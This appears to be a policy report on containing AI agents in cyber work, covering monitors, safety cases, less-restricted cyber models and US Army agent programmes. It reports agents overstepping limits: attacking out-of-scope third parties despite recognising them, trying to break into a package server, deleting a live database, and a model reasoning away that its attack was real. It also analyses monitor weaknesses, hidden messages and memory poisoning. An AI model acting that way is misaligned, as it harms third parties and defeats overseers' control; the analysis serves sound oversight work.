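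Supporting the monitoring claim would require a catch rate and a false-positive rate, preferably measured on planted escapes that the monitor's developers had not seen. Network logs and other records besides the agent's own transcript would also help. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pressed the company on such evidence, noting that Mythos 5 had correctly concluded that its attack could be real, then reasoned its way to rejecting that conclusion. The office also objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

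Since the automatic stop failed in September, a safety case would also need proof that the stop works. If drills are independent, it takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the stop fails less than 5 per cent of the time. Each drill should be timed from the first forbidden action and include the people who respond, or it could miss the kind of confusion that delayed staff in September.

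Evidence about the model's propensity to misbehave can carry less weight. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in its cyber incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking task deliberately broken so that it has no solution within scope. OpenAI's September agent exceeded its limits even though its training correctly penalised it for doing so. Either company could still reject a model for behaving badly in tests, but good behaviour in tests is a weak reason to loosen containment.

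Somebody also has to judge whether a safety case is good enough. OpenAI, which had introduced safety cases by November, says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Both can challenge the researchers, but both belong to the organisation that wants the training to go ahead. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence would make the safety case more convincing, especially if the reviewer could publish a disagreement.

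### What tight limits cost

One objection is that an agent with less access is less useful and a sealed test is less realistic. AISI had allowed open internet access in July for the sake of realism. The safeguards also use computing power and slow down work. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI has acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, and said in November that its new requirements were slowing model releases.

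OpenAI says the slower pace gives it more confidence to proceed safely. The developers also offer compromises to keep some realism in the tests. OpenAI's stored copy of the web lets agents practise research without a live connection. Anthropic may still allow internet access in a cyber test, after working out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges so that it can allow only the access a test needs. Its later Zero Energy test ran without internet access and could still measure advanced hacking skills.

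Cutting off an agent's access limits what it can do, but may also make it more likely to go out of scope if its tasks still need that access. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach, and it tried to break into the package server to get them. The September agent began testing its network access only after its permitted search had failed. The new checks that tasks are solvable, and OpenAI's training of agents to stop safely, are sensible responses to this problem.

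Those remedies suit training and testing, where the developer chooses the tasks and can close the network. Customers set their own tasks, and many need the agent to work on live systems. OpenAI accepts that it has to rely more on alignment and other controls as a model gains access. A successful containment test is therefore much stronger evidence that a training run in that environment is safe than that the same model can safely be given a customer's administrator password.

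## Authorised cyber work by defenders and armed forces

Some agents need powerful credentials to do their work. Penetration testers break into a company's systems at its request to find weaknesses before criminals do, and military cyber units may break into an enemy's systems. Both kinds of team have begun to use AI agents or plan to, and an agent that steals a password for them may be doing what they want. A monitor therefore can't treat an attack in itself as a sign that the agent is misbehaving.

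### Models with fewer restrictions

Cyber classifiers block a good deal of legitimate security work as well as attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI now vet security teams and loosen the restrictions for those they approve.

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to an invited group and did not plan to release it to the general public. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in critical software. Over 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic expected the work to include penetration testing. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project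 Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into the highest.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations |
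| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, testing patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Organisations |

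The share of advanced attack requests that the models complete differs greatly between access tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of such requests, which included bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary customers and 2.0 per cent for customers with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests. OpenAI trained the cyber version to refuse fewer of them.

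By late November, OpenAI was offering reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to customers with Daybreak Red, and customers needed separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the company's newest specialised model.

The defensive benefits look real, though most of the figures come from the companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes a programme in which outside experts check the models' work on 65 open-source projects. The programme produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, and the projects' maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, so checking and fixing flaws seems to take longer than finding them.

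### Checking the customer and checking the agent

Most of the stated safeguards concern the customer. OpenAI lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. It also requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. The October version of the rules added that people review automated safety flags by default.

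These checks make it harder for a criminal to get a less restricted model, but an honest customer's agent can still act outside its authorised scope. UK AISI's testers would presumably have qualified for these programmes, but their agents still attacked third parties. OpenAI acknowledges both problems, writing that reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse or misalignment.

Both companies largely let the customer set the scope. For Red Team Access, a company's or government's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. OpenAI tells customers to specify the authorised systems and actions, and to enforce those limits through the agent's permissions. In *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, it also asks them to keep people involved in high-impact findings and repairs.

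Some of these safeguards are only recommended. In August, OpenAI "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to turn on the automatic reviewer that can block risky actions, but did not say they had to. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that safeguards for security firms that use the models on their clients' systems "can include" defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work.

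OpenAI also recommends running agents in a sandbox, away from the open internet and sensitive live systems. A team looking for flaws in a copy of its own code can easily do this, but it is much harder for a team whose client wants to know whether an intruder could get into its live payment system.

The public programmes are poorly suited to military attacks. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. In October it was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. Daybreak is for defensive work on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Armed forces could still negotiate separate terms or build their own agents.

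### Agents at Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks for the US Army, set up a group called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for its cyber work. According to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, the task force has eight to ten people and took about 45 days to train agents to copy human workflows. It has avoided commercial frontier models, partly to show that the Army could build such agents itself. Seventeen groups of agents scan the military's network every day.

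By October the command had planned a Cyber Protection Team of agents, a unit normally made up of people who hunt for intruders. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command is using agents to secure, defend and attack networks. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all the work still had a human in the loop. Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

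Each agent has to qualify for its job, much as a soldier would. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* says that agents which make mistakes go back for more training. This is a sensible way to measure skill, but a skilled agent can still tend to act outside its scope. The Army also uses methods such as background checks and years of observation to judge whether a soldier will follow orders, but these have no obvious equivalent for a model trained in 45 days.

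Eubank said in October that none of the agents had yet strayed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He credited a tight framework that limits what they can do. If he is right, the clean record partly reflects those limits, and it is weaker evidence of how the agents would behave under the looser ones he hopes to introduce step by step.

The Army also wants agents that respond to attacks without waiting for a person. Its Project Griffin attracted 108 proposals, and the Army was due to announce two contracts on 16 October. Detection is further along. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) gives an 87 per cent success rate for a prototype of Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring system, and an Army adviser put it at roughly 90 per cent in 2026. Neither figure comes with a false-positive rate, which matters even more when an alarm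 triggers an action. If a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 machines a day on a network of 100,000, analysts get 100 false alarms a day, and an agent that disconnects every flagged machine would wrongly cut off 100 people.

Other US forces have been less specific in public. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, based on Politico's reporting, says that Cyber Command and the National Security Agency formed a task force in May to put commercial AI models on highly classified networks. A former deputy commander said such AI was becoming essential for both attack and defence, but the report does not specify which tools an agent would have. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* describes an Air Force strategy of constant monitoring and stronger network barriers, without announcing any agents. Armed forces elsewhere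 may have similar secret projects.

### An agent that copies and deletes itself

The most ambitious known US plan is offensive. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises documents that The Intercept obtained about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants an agent that can move through an enemy network, find its target, disable or delete it, and then destroy itself, ideally before anyone notices. In one scenario that officials presented to contractors, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer.

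It is not known whether anyone has built a working version. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

The design would remove much of what a monitor relies on. The agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", report back as little as possible and hide the messages it sends. METR judged in early 2026 that agents' poor stealth made it hard for them to run a robust rogue deployment. ECHOTRIBBLE's developers would be trying to fix that weakness. If one of its agents went out of scope, its operators and the owner of the damaged system might both have no record of what it did.

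### Who can order an attack

US doctrine treats a cyber attack much like other military attacks. The joint manual *Cyberspace Operations* (JP 3-12) separates work on the military's own networks from work on foreign ones. Under its 2018 edition, units run and defend their own networks largely on standing orders. To attack abroad or counter-attack an intruder's own machines, they need a specific order, issued after considering the scope, the rules of engagement and the objectives.

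The president and the defence secretary hold the authority for such an order and can delegate that authority. NSPM-13, a classified presidential memorandum from 2018, made delegation easier. US law requires the secretary to notify Congress of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours.

Targets go through their own approval process. Analysts work out what a proposed target is and does, intelligence staff and lawyers review it, and a commander approves the target list. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and a restricted list of valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions.

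Planners then have to make sure that operations don't interfere with one another, which is known in doctrine as deconfliction. For example, an intelligence agency may be reading messages on a server that a military unit wants to disable. Somebody has to decide whether the attack is worth losing the intelligence.

An agent that finds new targets by itself could skip all of these steps. ECHOTRIBBLE's operators could set triggers that limit what the agent attacks and where. If the triggers name particular machines that a commander has already approved, the agent only carries out the commander's decision. But if they describe a type of machine, such as any server running a certain program, the agent decides which machines fit. It could not know that another agency was using one of those machines unless somebody had told it.

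The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive may therefore require a review for a drone that selects its own targets, but it would not require one for an agent that selects which network to disable.

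Such an agent would still be subject to the orders and target approvals described above and to the law of war, which requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. These rules bind the people who use the agent, but they were not written to specify how its safeguards should be tested. Testing requirements would have to come from elsewhere, such as the Army's governance board.

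### Guidance for other organisations

Government guidance for civilian organisations is at an early stage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the standards agency NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on governing agents, including how to identify them and authorise what they do. NIST and the US cyber security agency CISA also have older frameworks for insider threats. David Soto, head of security at the company Trellix, wants these frameworks adapted for agents and calls the government's efforts "barely starting".

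A sensible first step is to give an agent its own account, which can have narrower permissions than an employee's and which staff can cancel in seconds. If the agent uses an employee's account, the logs may not show which of the two deleted a file, and staff can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

IT Brew reports that in May an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire live database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. An agent with its own identity and the same permissions could have done the same damage.

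In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and several partners also published principles for using AI with industrial equipment. They call for human oversight and a safe way for the equipment to fail. A hospital or power company needs both, but neither principle specifies how many harmful actions a monitor has to catch.

### 4,000 authorised attacks and ten mistakes

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions during an authorised attack. Of these, 4,000 are hostile-looking by design, such as password guesses and exploits run against approved machines. Ten more look hostile but are out of scope, and the remaining 990 look harmless.

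A monitor that flags everything hostile raises 4,010 alarms. It catches all ten out-of-scope actions, but these account for only 0.25 per cent of its alarms. The other 4,000 alarms are false positives, covering 80 per cent of the 4,990 in-scope actions. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need more than 33 hours. The monitor may be excellent at recognising attacks, and many tests would measure only that.

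Raising the alarm threshold would not help much. An authorised attack on a well-defended server may look more hostile than an unauthorised login to a supplier's computer with a stolen password, so a higher threshold could miss the login and still raise a false alarm about the attack.

The monitor needs the list of approved targets. Suppose it now flags any contact with a machine that isn't on the list. It would flag eight of the ten out-of-scope actions, but also 20 harmless ones, such as downloading a tool from a site that nobody thought to list.

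| What the monitor flags | Out-of-scope actions caught | Authorised actions flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that looks hostile | 10 of 10 | 4,000 of 4,990 | 0.25% |
| Contact with anything off the list | 8 of 10 | 20 of 4,990 | 29% |

The catch rate has fallen from 100 to 80 per cent, but the reviewer now has 28 alarms, which a person could read in 14 minutes. The operators could also have the network block every connection to an unlisted machine, as long as the agent's traffic passes through equipment they control. They can usually arrange that for a penetration test, but not once an agent is inside an enemy's network.

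The monitor also needs access to the list. A security firm can enter its client's addresses, but an armed force may be unwilling to give a software company a list of enemy targets. Without that list, the company's own monitoring would be in the situation described in the first row. In that case, the monitor would have to run inside the military, with its list stored where the agent can't edit it.

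### What the list cannot settle

The two actions the second monitor missed were on approved machines. Perhaps the agent was allowed to copy files from a server but also deleted some. A list of targets has to include what the agent may do to each one, and for how long. If a ceasefire begins at noon, an attack at 12:05 is out of scope even though the target hasn't changed.

An address may also stop belonging to the target. Cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, so an address that a military supplier used on Monday could belong to a clinic's booking system by Friday. One server can also host both the supplier and the clinic at the same time.

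A list of approved targets can be wrong from the start. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a fictional target had the name of a real company. Checking an agent against the list shows only whether it did what the operators wrote down, so the people who approve the targets have to find errors in the list itself.

Even a correct list of approved targets doesn't establish whether an attack is proportionate. Disabling a power station's control system may stop a radar and also a hospital's ventilators. The attack targets a single approved machine, but the harm depends on what else uses the station's electricity that day, which a monitor can't detect from network traffic.

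### An adversary who can lie to the agent

Laboratory control tests usually use a passive network, but in real cyber operations an adversary may try to fool the agent. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) worried that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists memory poisoning among the risks of security agents. An attacker plants false information in the notes an agent keeps, and the agent later relies on it. For example, a defender's agent might read a planted note saying that a server belongs to an approved tester, then ignore everything that server does.

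An adversary could also protect a military server with a "no access" banner like the one that restrained a model in Anthropic's replays. An army would then want agents that ignore such banners, and those agents would be more dangerous if they reached a real hospital's network.

Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, described a future Army project to deceive attackers' agents by luring them away from important systems so that they waste their computing budget elsewhere. If that works on an enemy's agents, a similar deception might work on the Army's own agents.

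### Reviewers who are late or out of reach

Army Cyber Command's teams of agents check in with people every day. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, about 160 actions an hour, an agent working around the clock would take about 3,840 actions between check-ins. That may be acceptable for an agent that only writes reports or reads logs, but an agent that can change live systems could do damage up to a day before a person reviews it.

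Closer supervision reduces the time that agents save. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. That makes the agent about 65 times faster. If checking its work takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, the check adds 13 days, and the whole task is only about nine times faster. This is still a large gain, but a commander under pressure may be tempted to skip the check to save more time.

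The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE agents to work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to other networks, so operators might not be able to reach them. If so, an operator who learned that the target list was wrong could not recall the agent. Its limits would have to be right before deployment, because nobody could review an alarm in time.

### Effects that spread

Agents are even harder to recall if they copy themselves. Suppose an agent makes three copies of itself, each copy makes three more, and so on, as in the scenario with the iPad and the two computers. After five rounds there are 364 agents, including the original. If an order to stop has an independent 99 per cent chance of reaching each one, the chance that it reaches all of them is less than 3 per cent, and any agent it misses may go on copying itself.

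Damage can also spread without any further decision by the attacker. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, whereas a language-model agent could in principle recognise that it had reached a foreign hospital and stop, or find another way into a system when its first attempt failed.

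Hyrum Anderson, head of the security company Abundant, is concerned about the route an agent would take to its target. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, he asks whether it might pass through a US water utility that the enemy was using as a base, and take down the utility too. The utility would not be on the list of approved targets, even though the agent's final target would be.

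A laboratory can restore its simulated network from a saved copy after every run. A real organisation can restore its files if the backups survive, but that doesn't make copied secrets confidential again or undo an outage at a water plant.

### Speed, and where it is needed

Military officers argue that they have little choice. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. The head of Air Forces Cyber, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, said that AI agents now cut the time needed to prepare an attack from months or years to minutes and seconds. Pugh asked how the Army would respond to thousands of autonomous attacks. If 1,000 arrived in a day and each took an analyst half an hour, the Army would need more than 60 analysts working full shifts on them.

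Pugh also argues that US restraint would not stop others from using the technology. That is true of hostile states and criminals, and is a good reason to give defenders capable agents. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an official Army article, describes AI tools that search huge amounts of network data, letting one analyst do the work of many. These tools find threats but leave the response to soldiers, so they provide some of the benefit with much less risk.

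The opposing argument is that agents lack the judgement that armed forces expect even of junior soldiers. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the research organisation RAND, told The Intercept that armies trust a 19-year-old corporal with a loaded weapon partly because he knows enough about the world to think "I probably shouldn’t do that". Marcellino does not think current public AI has this judgement. Test results support his view, since some agents that attacked out-of-scope systems recognised that they were attacking outsiders and continued.

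Speed is a much stronger argument for autonomy in defence than in attack. An intruder can take over a network in hours, so a defender who waits for approval may lose it. The Army owns its network, keeps the logs and can reconnect a machine that an agent has wrongly cut off. An attacker usually chooses when to begin, and may have weeks to prepare and get a target approved. Autonomy may still be useful to an attacker when operators can't reach the agent, but they also can't stop the agent during that time.

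The Army could therefore let agents isolate its own machines automatically, while requiring a person to approve deleting data or acting on anyone else's network. Eubank said the command would start with its own part of the network and had not yet decided which actions agents could take. ECHOTRIBBLE, by contrast, requires minimal oversight in the kind of operation where mistakes are hardest to see and undo.
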